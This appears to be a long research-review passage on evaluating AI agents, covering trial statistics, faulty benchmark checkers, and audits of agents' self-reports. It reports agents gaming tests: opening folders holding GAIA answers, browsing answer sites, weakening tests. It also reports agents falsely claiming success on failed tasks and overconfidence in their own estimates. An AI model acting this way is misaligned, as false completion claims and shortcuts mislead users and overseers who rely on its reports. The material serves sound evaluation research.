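The formula underestimates how many runs are needed when that number is very small, because it assumes that the tester already knows the standard deviation. A tester with only one run of each agent can't estimate it from those runs. The formula also accounts only for variation between runs on the same 500 tasks. Nine runs may be enough to show that one agent is two points better on SWE-bench Verified, but not that it is two points better at software repairs in general.

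For that broader claim, Miller gives a formula for the number of tasks. It includes the variance across tasks in the true difference between the agents, which more trials can't reduce. In Miller's example, where this variance is 1/9, a tester needs about 970 independent tasks to detect a three-point difference, even if chance doesn't affect an agent's results on a given task. By the same formula, a two-point difference would take about 2,200. In Miller's example of a test with 198 tasks, increasing the trials per task from one to ten reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5, and unlimited trials would reduce it only to 6.6.

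Official guidance supports this kind of planning but leaves testers to choose the numbers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends running several trials per item, recording how many, and using power analysis to choose the number of items. The guide formally excludes tests of agents but says that many of its practices apply to them. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026), NIST invited comments on a draft guide that does cover agents.

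The international guide also recommends that testers agree on their methods before collecting data. This should include the number of trials. A tester who checks the results at five equally spaced points and stops as soon as a difference looks significant will wrongly find a difference between identical agents about 14% of the time, not 5%.

### Small samples and rare failures

The usual formula for a 95% interval is unreliable when there are few trials or the pass rate is close to 0% or 100%. If an agent passes nine out of ten trials of a task, the formula gives an interval from 71% to 109%. If it passes all ten, the standard error is zero, which implies that the agent is certain to pass every time. The 2025 position paper *When Not to Rely on the Central Limit Theorem in LLM Evaluation*, cited by Mustahsan's team, warns that such intervals are too narrow for small tests. The Wilson interval,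 a standard alternative, gives 60% to 98% for nine passes out of ten.

When an agent has never failed, the airline can ask how high its failure rate could be without making such a clean record surprising. If the agent fails each trial independently with probability f, it passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of f that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f ≈ 3/n

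Ten clean trials give an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate, so they don't rule out a failure rate of one request in four. The approximation gives 30% because it is less accurate for small n. It takes about 300 clean trials to support a failure rate below 1%, and about 3,000 to support one below 0.1%. Supporting the 99.999% at the top of Rabanser and colleagues' range for unsupervised high-stakes work would take about 300,000 clean trials.

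An agent's true failure rate also has to be well below 1% for it to have a good chance of passing 300 trials in a row. An agent that fails 0.5% of the time will pass all 300 only 22% of the time. If one trial fails, the airline would need about 473 trials in total, with no other failures, to support the same claim. If the airline changes the agent's instructions to fix the failure, it is testing a different agent and should start counting again.

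The calculation requires independent trials of requests drawn at random from those the agent will receive. Three hundred trials of one refund request show only how the agent handles that request. If the airline instead runs ten trials of each of 30 requests, and the agent either always passes or always fails a given request, the repeats add no information and the upper bound is about 10%, not 1%. Several versions of one scenario can cause the same problem, as can trials that share leftover data or a server fault. An agent might also misread a clause of the airline's policy that doesn't affect any of the test requests, in which case the trials would not reveal the error.

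### Intraclass correlation

Mustahsan's team propose that testers publish a measure called the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) alongside accuracy. Medical researchers use it to check whether repeated measurements of the same patient agree. For agents it is

ICC = between-task variance / (between-task variance + within-task variance)

The ICC is 1 for Agent A, which always passes the same eight tasks out of ten, and 0 for Agent B, which passes every task 80% of the time. For pass-or-fail results, 1 minus the ICC equals the gap between pass@1 and pass^2 divided by the largest gap possible at that pass@1. The earlier comparison of agents used this ratio to adjust for accuracy.

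With 64 trials per question, the researchers found ICCs between 0.30 and 0.77 on GAIA, depending on the model and the difficulty level. On FRAMES, a test that requires agents to combine facts from several documents, the ICCs ranged from 0.50 to 0.74. The researchers suggest that a company replacing one agent with another should trust a gain in accuracy only if the ICC also rises.

Their own results show why this rule can mislead. On FRAMES, with web search, GPT-5 had 77% accuracy and an ICC of 0.50, while GPT-4o had 64% accuracy and an ICC of 0.74. Under this rule, a company should distrust GPT-5's higher accuracy. Yet the published variances imply that GPT-5 would pass the same question twice in a row about 68% of the time, compared with 57% for GPT-4o. An agent that passed each task 99% of the time would have an ICC of 0, because its pass rate would not vary between tasks. The ICC is more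 useful for planning a test, since it shows whether more of the variation comes from differences between tasks or from chance.

The researchers recommend 8 to 16 trials per task for easier sets of tasks and at least 32 for hard ones, because their ICC estimates kept falling until about those numbers of trials. Most of that fall comes from how they calculated the ICC. They estimated the between-task variance from the observed task averages, which also vary by chance, especially when there are few trials. The standard formula subtracts this chance variation. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) uses that formula for other measurements of AI models, and the table applies it to the published figures for GAIA's easiest and hardest levels.

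| Model and level | Published ICC, 2 trials | Published ICC, 64 trials | Corrected ICC, 2 trials | Corrected ICC, 64 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Level 1 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5, Level 1 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o, Level 3 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5, Level 3 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

After the correction, two trials per task give almost the same ICC as 64 in three of the four cases, and also for both models on Level 2. The exception is GPT-4o on the hardest level, where it passed only 6.6% of trials. Its corrected ICC reaches 0.28 with eight trials. The recommended numbers are therefore probably too high for estimating the ICC, which combines information from all the tasks. They may still be too low for other purposes, such as estimating an agent's pass rate on one important task.

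### The cost of repetition

Running every task many times takes a lot of computing time. Bjarnason and colleagues used about 3,500 hours of processor time on the 40,000 trials that used models they hosted themselves, or about five minutes per trial. At that rate, the 36 full runs needed to detect a one-point gain would take nearly 1,600 hours for each agent. The researchers accept that this is a serious problem for universities and other groups with little computing power, but argue that decisions based on noise cost more in the long run.

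That argument is convincing only if the result will affect a decision. A researcher needs the 36 runs to claim a one-point improvement. If the airline would replace its agent only for a ten-point gain, a few runs of each agent on a large set of tasks would be enough. It can also reduce the cost by comparing agents on the same tasks and, as the international guide advises, by starting with a small trial to find faults in the test before paying for the rest.

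All nine HAL tests together cost more than $47,000. Hardy and colleagues estimate that a balanced selection of tasks would rank models about as reliably for $19,000, and that about 14 tasks from each test would give a somewhat less reliable ranking for $8,144. These estimates apply to ranking models across different kinds of work. They don't show how much a tester could save when measuring consistency, because the data contained very few repeated trials.

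Testing for rare failures offers no comparable saving. If each trial costs 50 cents, the airline can support a claim that the failure rate is below 1% for about $150, but supporting a claim that it is below 0.001% would cost $150,000 and require a huge supply of realistic requests. Having a person approve every refund above a certain amount might be cheaper.

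## Whether the predefined criteria measure real success

A checker can pass a trial in which the agent failed, or fail a trial in which it succeeded. Suppose the airline's agent truly succeeds in 70% of trials, and its checker credits 10% of the failures and rejects 5% of the successes. The measured pass rate is

0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.695

This is close enough to 70% that the errors would be easy to miss, yet 6.5% of the verdicts are wrong. About one in nine trials marked as failures actually succeeded, so a developer reading them to find out what went wrong will sometimes look for a fault that isn't there.

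The errors nearly cancel only because the agent's true pass rate is about 70%. With the same checker, an agent that never succeeds would score 10%, and one that always succeeds would score 95%. A real gap of ten points between two agents would appear as 8.5 points. If the airline knew both error rates, it could recover the true pass rate by subtracting 0.10 from the measured rate and dividing by 0.85, as long as the checker's error rates are the same for every agent.

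Extra trials bring the measured rate closer to 69.5%, not 70%. Checker errors can also look like inconsistency in the agent. If the errors are random, an agent that always succeeds would have a pass^8 of only 66%, and one that never succeeds would have a pass@8 of 57%. If the checker instead always rejects the correct result on one task in twenty, the agent that always succeeds would have a pass^8 of 95% and would seem unable to do those tasks. Code-based checkers tend to make repeatable errors like this.

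### Audits of existing tests

The errors that Cuadron and colleagues (2025) found in the 24 faulty τ-bench airline tasks included wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues found that removing those tasks improved calibration, as mentioned earlier, and significantly raised accuracy, but did not reliably improve consistency. Wrong answer keys could explain this, because an agent marked as failing a task every time already counts as perfectly consistent on it.

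The second version, τ²-bench, also has lenient checkers. *Veritas* (2026) audited the official checkers of several tests by running them on prepared results, some deliberately wrong. On 33 of 146 τ²-bench tasks, the checker accepted a near miss, although it rejected an agent that did nothing. On another 24, an agent that did nothing passed the database comparison. Requests that the agent should refuse have this weakness, because the correct final database is the same as the starting one. If the airline compared only databases, an agent that crashed before answering the thirty-hour passenger would pass.

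In 36 of the 106 audited tasks in DeepSWE, a coding test, the reference solution still got full marks after one block of its changes was deleted. Another audited checker ignored wrong entries when grading a list of genes, so an agent could add more of them without losing marks.

SWE-Bench Pro has more faults that make tasks unfairly hard. OpenAI had recommended this coding benchmark as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. Investigator agents supervised by a researcher confirmed faults in 200, while software engineers found faults in 249, with five engineers reviewing each task. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned. El Filali and Bedar say that such tests measure guesswork instead of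 capability. Other tests checked too little, and some instructions pointed towards the wrong behavior. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation.

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, or about 10% of all tasks. Tests that check too little can't explain all of these passes, since reviewers found such tests in only 4% to 9% of tasks. Models may have guessed some of the missing requirements or remembered the original code.

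What auditors choose to examine partly determines whether they find mostly false passes or mostly false failures. *Veritas* tested the checkers with wrong results and found mainly that they were too lenient. For *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a test of physics research, the task writers read GPT-6 Astra's attempts to see why they had failed, and reviewers checked the writers' reports. Nine of 168 trials had been wrongly marked as failures.

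*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), in which agents rebuild old software, reports 28 checker defects. Of these, 24 rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model. People investigate surprising failures but have less reason to question passes. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examined 150 trajectories, all marked as failures, and acknowledges that this design can't detect false passes.

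In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited the checkers of 142 simulated robot tasks from three tests, looking for both failures marked as successes and successes marked as failures. The models in these tests control robots instead of databases, but the checkers work much like the airline's.

A language model wrote down what each instruction required and, separately, what the checker's code tested. Where the two differed, it proposed a situation that the checker would misjudge, built it in the simulator and ran the original checker. Of 568 proposed situations, 183 produced the predicted verdict. A second model then looked at pictures of each scene without seeing the code and rejected about two-thirds of these cases. After the researchers removed duplicates, 61 defects in 49 tasks remained, and two people confirmed all of them.

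Forty of the defects let incomplete work pass, and 21 rejected work that satisfied the instruction. In RoboTwin 2.0, many checkers read the command sent to the robot's gripper instead of the position of its fingers, so a robot could get credit for putting an object down while still holding it. In RoboDojo, most defects were conditions that the instructions never mentioned. After the researchers repaired the checkers and rescored the same trials, scores generally fell on RoboTwin and RoboCasa365 and rose on RoboDojo. The verdict changed in up to 9.1% of a model's trials, but no model changed rank.

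The checker's errors could give one model a large advantage over another on the same task. In a task that required pressing a bell, the original checker counted a trial as a success even if the gripper stopped above the bell. With the repaired checker, one model kept all its successes, another's success rate fell from 95% to 20%, and a third lost every success. Correcting every model's score by the checker's average error rate could not have recovered these results.

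Software testers have used such audits for longer. Song and colleagues recount that the Agentic Benchmark Checklist (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) made "outcome validity" a core requirement, meaning that a pass should indicate that the agent completed the task. UTBoost (Yu and colleagues, 2025) added tests to SWE-bench, which changed the scores of 24% to 41% of leaderboard entries.

### Passing without doing the task

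An agent can also pass by finding the answer. Princeton audited the scaffold that it used for GAIA and closed three routes by which agents could reach the correct answers:

- The file with each task's input also contained the answer. The scaffold gave the agent only part of this file, but the agent could open the folder that held all of it.
- The paths of attached files included GAIA's name, which told the agent that it was taking a well-known public test.
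- Some of the websites that agents could browse host copies of the answers. Princeton found many cases in which an agent went straight to one of them.

Princeton removed the answers from the input files and the test's name from the file paths, and blocked common sites that host the test. The same audit also found faults that had lowered scores. For example, the agent failed every task with an Excel file because the scaffold lacked a software component.

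Agents can take shortcuts other than finding the answer. A coding agent that can see the tests may write a program that works only for the tested inputs, and one that can edit the tests may weaken them. If the checker looks only at the status field, an agent that handles complaints might mark a case as resolved without contacting the customer. An agent can do any of these things without intending to cheat. The robot that stopped above the bell may simply have missed, and *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* says that its audit can't establish what an agent intended.

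Testers can make shortcuts harder by keeping grading materials away from the agent. In *Claw-Eval*, Ye and colleagues add the grading scripts and reference answers only after the agent has stopped. The simulated services also log every request, so the checker doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of what it did. Rabanser and colleagues recommend generating new variants of each task, which makes published answers less useful.

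### Code that passes its tests but fails review

Code that passes a test without cheating may still not be code that a project would use. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the AI evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a software project, to review 296 changes that five models had written for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The automated tests had passed 265 of the changes and failed 31. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted. They didn't know which changes came from an AI.

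The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so their judgement is also noisy. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34%, for example, becomes 50%. After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test score (standard error 2.7 points), compared with 35 points before it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that pass the tests, even after allowing for noise.

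Dividing by 68% assumes that maintainers reject good AI changes as often as good human ones. It also treats every rejection of a human change as noise, although the project's standards may have risen since it originally accepted that change.

Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and these are failures by almost any standard. Others had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, which a small edit might fix. To check whether maintainers' fussiness explained the gap, METR also counted a change as successful if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human changes passed by this measure, but the models' scores were still roughly half their test scores.

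The opposite error, where tests reject a valid change, seems less common here. Maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests for 27 tasks, and METR found one task where the tests had made this error.

Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review, so METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the gap may be different for current agents.

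The study is weak evidence about the pace of progress. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. Data from five models also can't support the conclusion of *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a LessWrong essay, that models had not improved at programming for over a year. The essay bases this on finding that a flat line fits METR's acceptance data better than a rising one. Acceptance rates also miss some improvements. The rate barely rose between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, but many changes that would have failed the tests now had only style problems.

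Human reviewers need expertise, and they also should not know whether a person or an AI wrote the change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willingly they would accept human and AI changes that had passed automated checks. For changes that reorganise code without altering what it does, 146 people rated the AI version lower and 21 rated it higher. A tester who used their verdicts as the success criterion would partly measure attitudes to AI. Testers can also write the maintainers' standards into the test. Cognition, which makes coding agents, did this in its FrontierCode test and reports a false-pass rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's, according to The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026).

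### What a criterion should contain

A database comparison detects a wrong refund, but not an agent that emails one passenger's itinerary to another. Success criteria should therefore list forbidden actions as well as the correct end state. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes 201 test tasks designed around such side effects. In one type of task, the user asks the agent to move a meeting to 11 a.m., and the agent breaks the rules if it also sends new invitations to guests from outside the company.

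Some actions are forbidden only until the agent has asked for clarification. In one *Claw-Eval* task, the agent has to notify "Manager Zhang" about a budget review, but the contact list contains three people named Zhang. Messaging any of them without asking which one is meant reduces the score to zero. Nine of the 14 models scored zero in all three trials. A checker that looked only for a message to the right Zhang might have passed some of these models for guessing correctly.

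A criterion should also set a limit on cost, because some agents do much better when they spend more. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 32% of *Claw-Eval*'s general tasks in all three trials with a low reasoning budget and 56% with a high one. GPT-5.4 gained less than four points from any increase. Agents with similar pass rates can also have very different costs. Ye and colleagues divide the total cost of running every task three times by the number of tasks an agent passed every time. The result was $2.74 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and $0.58 for GLM 5 Turbo, whose pass^3 was about one point higher. If the airline can spend only a dollar on each request, it should count any trial that costs more as a failure.

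Failures also differ in severity. *Claw-Eval* penalises every forbidden action equally, because its designers think an agent that takes even one irreversible forbidden action isn't ready for use. Rabanser and colleagues instead weight violations at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 according to severity. Their safety score is

safety = 1 − probability of a violation × average severity

An agent scores 0.99 whether it commits a minor violation in 4% of trials or a severe one in 1%. The airline would probably prefer many slightly late confirmations to a few leaks of passport details, but the formula gives both the same score. The airline should therefore count severe failures separately and set a limit specifically for them.

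### Model judges and pass thresholds

A model judge is a poor choice for detecting forbidden actions if code can detect them. Ye and colleagues gave a judge the full conversation, including the tool calls, and the source code of the checker. It missed 12 (44%) of the 27 safety violations that their combination of code and model judges had found. When it was also given the services' logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms. The judge could read a rule but didn't apply it reliably, and it sometimes excused the agent's violations.

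Two people who didn't know which system had flagged each case agreed that all 12 were violations. This supports using code, but 27 cases are too few to estimate the miss rate precisely. The comparison also can't reveal violations that both systems missed.

Model judges did better on open-ended rubric items, such as the quality of a written answer. In a sample of 300, their scores exactly matched the human scores 95% of the time. But if a task had seven such items and the errors were independent, the judge would match the human scores on all seven only about 70% of the time, although one wrong item would often leave the overall verdict unchanged.

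Two judges with the same overall accuracy can make different mistakes. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) compared several judging systems that use the same model. Two had nearly equal F1 scores, a measure that combines wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections, but one wrongly rejected about 45 more rubric items than the other each time it graded the test. A judge that is too lenient inflates the scores of weak agents and can reward bad work if developers use it in training. Testers should therefore publish the two error rates separately. An agent's confident closing message can also mislead a judge.

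The pass threshold is part of the criterion too. Small changes to *Claw-Eval*'s threshold barely affected the ranking by pass^3, but lowering it from 0.75 to 0.60 changed the order of about nine of the 91 pairs of models. Reducing the weight of task completion from 80% of the score to 50% changed the order of about ten pairs.

Many of these models were almost tied. On the general tasks, four of them had a pass^3 between 55.9% and 57.8%, a difference of three tasks out of 161, so almost any change to the scoring could reorder them. Only a much larger change could put Kimi K2.5, at 36.6%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, at 70.8%. An airline choosing among the four needs a threshold based on what its passengers require, or a reason other than the ranking.

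### Inspecting and repairing a criterion

Even with these faults, a fixed test has an advantage over informal judgement. Testers found the faults because someone had written the criteria down. They can repair a flawed criterion and apply it again to every agent, which they can't do with a manager's impression that an agent works well.

Song and colleagues repaired the checkers by making them measure whether the gripper was still touching the object, removing conditions that the instructions didn't mention, and requiring success to last for one second so that a toppling stack of blocks no longer passed. They then confirmed that the new checkers accepted 1,233 expert demonstrations, and also tested the checkers on the situations that had exposed the 61 defects.

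Agents can also help find faults in a test. In *Vero* (2026), agents write software along with mathematical proofs that it meets a specification. An agent that can't succeed may instead submit a proof that the specification is faulty, for example because no program could satisfy it or because its requirements contradict one another. A computer checks the proof, so the testers don't have to trust the agent's claim. The testers used this method to correct the test while building it.

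Repairing the criteria can introduce a new bias. If testers read only one agent's failures, as the *FrontierPhysics* reviewers did with GPT-6 Astra, they will find the kinds of correct solutions that this agent tends to produce. Correcting only those verdicts would raise its score relative to the others. Testers should apply each repair to all the agents and look for false passes as carefully as they look for false failures. Some repairs also need new trials, because a stored trajectory may not contain the evidence that the new criterion requires.

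### Evidence that a criterion is good enough

A tester can begin by running the checker on cases with known answers. *Back to Basics* (2026), a study of agents that use websites, made three cases from each valid recording of a person doing a task. The complete recording should pass, while the same recording cut off just before the last required step and an empty attempt should both fail. The robot audit suggests adding a fourth case, a correct result reached by an unusual route, because many of the faulty checkers worked perfectly on expert demonstrations.

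Prepared cases can't cover everything agents do, so people also need to judge real trials without seeing the checker's verdict. In *Back to Basics*, a person labeled 120 of 3,759 agent trials, with extra cases where the two checkers disagreed. A later review of every task led the team to correct more checkers and remove seven tasks.

Small audits leave a lot of uncertainty about whether an answer key is right. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents stop an analysis when the data don't justify continuing. Experts agreed with its answer key on 39 of 40 decisions where the key's answer was to stop, but on only 16 of 20 where it was to continue. With so few decisions in the second group, the true agreement rate there could plausibly be from 58% to 92%.

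How accurate the checker must be depends on what its results will be used to decide. A checker that wrongly rejects 5% of successes can still show that one agent is twenty points better than another, if its error rates are the same for both. It can't show that an agent is 99% reliable, because even a perfect agent would score 95%. False passes matter more when an airline wants to let an agent issue refunds unsupervised. To support a claim that fewer than 1% of the checker's passes are false, someone would have to examine about 300 randomly chosen passes and find no false ones.

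## Why agents' reports of their own success differ from test results

For some tasks, such as handling a complaint about a lost suitcase, no database can show whether the agent did the work properly. The quickest evidence of success is then the agent's own report. This can be a forecast before the agent starts, an estimate afterwards of the chance that it succeeded, or a claim at the end that the work is done.

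An agent's forecast, later estimate and closing claim can disagree within a single trial. The airline's refund agent might forecast a 95% chance of success because refund requests are usually simple, lower its estimate to 70% because the passenger was vague about the booking time, and still close with "Your refund has been processed." The airline could use forecasts to choose which requests to give the agent, and later estimates to choose which results a person should review. The passenger usually sees only the closing claim. If an agent claims that a task is done and the checked state shows that it isn't, the trial is a false success.

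### Calibration and discrimination

The Princeton study's calibration score is 1 minus the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated confidence and pass rate, so a perfectly calibrated agent scores 1. Its discrimination score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is 1 if every success has higher confidence than every failure, and 0.5 if the agent states its confidence at random or always states the same confidence.

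The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and result, depends on both. If a trial has probability p of passing and the agent states c, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The first part comes from luck, and the second is the penalty for stating anything other than p. Lower scores are better.

Suppose agents C and D each pass seven of ten trials. Agent C reports a 70% chance of success on every trial. Agent D reports 90% on the seven trials it passed and 80% on the three it failed.

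| | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| Agent D | 0.31 | 1 | 0.20 |

Agent C is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the airline find the three failures. Agent D badly overrates its failures, yet a person who reviewed every result below 85% would catch all of them. The two Brier scores are almost equal, so a tester who published only those scores would hide this difference. D's fault is also easier to correct, because once the airline has learned from past trials that results D rates at 80% are failures, it can convert D's figures into accurate ones. Converting C's figures wouldn't help, since C states 70% for successes and failures alike.

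### Overconfidence on 100 software repairs

Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro and had GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempt them. For each task, three new instances of the same model estimated the chance of success. One made a forecast from the task description and the existing code, another reviewed the finished change, and a third was told to look for bugs in the change before giving an estimate. All three could read files but not run the code. Each cell in the table shows the average estimate, with the AUROC in brackets.

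| Model | Tasks passed | Forecast | Review | Review for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

Every average estimate is far above the pass rate, and the errors were mostly overestimates. Across all the methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for passed tasks were below 30%. Always stating the model's true pass rate, regardless of the task, would have given a better (lower) Brier score than the best in the experiment: 0.23 versus 0.31 for GPT, 0.17 versus 0.51 for Gemini and 0.20 versus 0.26 for Claude.

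Faulty tests can't explain the whole gap. OpenAI considers roughly 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks broken. Even if the tests had recorded a correct repair as a failure in every one of those tasks, the true success rates would have been about 65%, 52% and 57%, still below the average review estimates. Under that extreme assumption, though, Claude's gap would be only four points.

The results for discrimination are much less certain because there were only 100 tasks and as few as 22 successes. The 95% interval runs from 0.46 to 0.70 for GPT's reviews and from 0.42 to 0.67 for Claude's, so the reviewers may have been guessing, or they may have had a modest ability to spot failures.

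The assessor was a separate instance, so the experiment tested whether a model can judge work done by a copy of itself, not what an agent reports about work still in its own context. An agent that has just run its own tests might know more than a separate assessor, or it might repeat the assumptions it made while working.

The researchers also asked for estimates after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Claude's average fell from 58% to 17% and GPT's from 67% to 47%, but confidence fell about as much on tasks that later passed as on those that failed. Stopping every trial with falling confidence would therefore also stop trials that would have passed. Gemini was a partial exception, because its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 as the trials progressed.

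Asking several models did not solve the problem either. When the three models forecast whether a repair would pass, they all agreed on 87% of the tasks, but they were right in only 13% of those cases. Favouritism towards a model's own work is not the main cause of the overconfidence. In a small comparison on 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini both gave higher estimates to GPT's changes than to Gemini's, and each was overconfident about both its own changes and the other's.

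### How often failed work ends in a claim of success

Most agents that fail without noticing also say they have finished. The measured rate of this behavior depends on the test and on the denominator researchers use.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, analysed 9,876 published τ²-bench trials from eight models. A program searched the last message of each failed trial for claims of completion such as "has been processed" and for admissions such as "I'm unable to". Of 1,730 failures, 616 contained only a claim of completion, 753 only an admission or a handover, and 361 both or neither. A person who read 200 of the classified messages agreed with the program on 91.5%. But the method identifies false successes only from a message's wording and a failed check, so it could include an agent that truthfully confirmed a refund it had paid against the airline's policy.

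The second part of Advani's study used AppWorld, which tests agents on simulated apps for email, payments and shopping. An agent records "success" or "fail" in a database when it finishes, so this part doesn't depend on wording. Advani excluded two of the four scaffolds because they always recorded success, and also excluded 3,120 trials in which the agent recorded nothing. In 1,425 of the remaining 1,879 failures, the agent had recorded success. That is 75.8% of failures with an explicit status, but a lower share of all failures. The models were also old, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

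*Finding the Right Fit* (2026), a study of how models and scaffolds work together, examined 45 failed tasks. The agent wrote a closing report in 35 of them, and in every report it said it had verified all the requirements.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares the claims in 435 reports with the record of what each agent had done. The reports come from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between developers and coding agents doing real work instead of test tasks. In the paper, a claim is unfaithful if the record contradicts it or doesn't support it. Even a report on successful work can contain an unfaithful claim, for example when the agent miscounts the files it created.

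People can see the same problem in robots. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, control of a simulated robot arm for 30 tasks. The agents decided when to stop, and a scorer they couldn't consult checked the outcome. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar hidden check on 25 tasks, with 75 attempts by each agent. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes VIGIL, a household test in which a robot sees only camera images, receives no signal that an action has worked, and must end with a report.

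| Test | Total | Share with a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 1,730 failed trials | 36% |
| AppWorld | 1,879 failed trials with a recorded status | 76% |
| *Finding the Right Fit* | 35 failed tasks with a closing report | 100% |
| RUIBench | Failed episodes, one layout of each task | 82% (Claude Code), 71% (Codex) |
| CodeActionBench | Failed attempts by each of three agents | 15%, 34% and 27% |
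| VIGIL | All 1,000 episodes | 25% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 70% (Claude Sonnet 4) |
| SWE-chat | 435 sampled reports, on good or bad work | 37% |

The VIGIL row gives the figures for two of the models and includes wrong reports about an object's state, such as whether a lamp is on.

A person who has just received a completion claim needs a different figure, the share of such claims that are false. In RUIBench, this was only 26% for Claude Code and 22% for Codex, because the agents also claimed success on the many tasks they completed. On τ²-bench, it would be about 7% if all 8,146 successful trials had ended in a claim of completion. The airline can use this figure to judge how far to trust a completion claim, whereas the share of failures reported as successes shows how seldom the agent warns that it has failed.

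The rate of false claims also varies widely within a single test. Among τ²-bench failures, the share with a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The share was 45% for airline tasks but only 3% for telephone support, where the simulated customer operates the phone and can see that it still doesn't work. Advani treats this as only a hint that a second observer prevents false claims, because telephone support differs from the other tasks in other ways too.

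Some agents succeed without reporting it, so a missing report of success is weak evidence of failure. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 VIGIL episodes but never reported it in 201 of them, often because it kept moving around until it ran out of steps.

It is unclear whether false reports are becoming more common. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, a 2026 analysis of 20,574 developer sessions, found that inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of the problems users ran into between February 2025 and April 2026. The overall rate of problems fell over the same period, so the share could have grown without any increase in false reports.

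### What causes the difference

An agent often judges its work using the same mistaken belief that caused it to fail. *DevicesWorld* (2026), a test of agents that work across several devices, describes failures in which the agent's plan left out something the user had asked for. An agent that then checks its work against the plan will miss the omission. In *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of self-assessment by simulated household robots, one agent had to wash its face and eat some bread. It picked up an aubergine, ate it, and reported progress with 96% confidence, giving as its reason that it had eaten the bread.

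These errors also build on one another. After wrongly reporting progress on one step, the agents in *EmbodiedMonitor* usually became more confident about the whole task. When they changed their forecast while making a false progress report, their predicted completion rose by an average of 31 percentage points and the forecast's accuracy fell by 27.

Bai and colleagues found evidence that an agent's own history makes it worse at judging whether it succeeded. They showed a new instance of the model behind Codex only the final images that Codex had already received, and it recognised 81% of Codex's false claims of success as failures. A judge that rejected every claim would also catch all the false ones, so the new instance's value as a judge depends on how many true claims it accepts. But the result does show that the failures were often visible in the images. The new instances in the software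 experiment did worse, perhaps because it is harder to spot a fault in code without running it than to see a fallen block in an image.

Seeing a plausible result can also make a reviewer overconfident. One task in the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues was to add a new dark-mode setting to a browser. The forecasting instance gave a 45% chance of success because the exact name of the setting would be hard to find. The reviewing instance saw a tidy change and gave 82%, but the change failed. For all three models, forecasts had a higher AUROC than ordinary reviews even though the forecaster had less information, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

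The robots in *EmbodiedMonitor* don't fit this pattern well. Confidence in the final assessment distinguished successes from failures better than confidence in the forecast for five of the eight models, and worse for the other three. The robots had seen the effects of their actions, whereas the code reviewers had only read a proposed change, so anchoring may matter most when a reviewer can't observe the result.

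The evidence that confident wording misleads model judges is stronger. Advani asked five models to separate false successes from real ones on τ²-bench, using five sets of instructions. The best AUROC was 0.64, from a judge that had not seen the agent's closing message. Among failed trials, three judges rated those with confident closing language as much more complete than those with an honest admission. Giving the judges the full task specification did not help.

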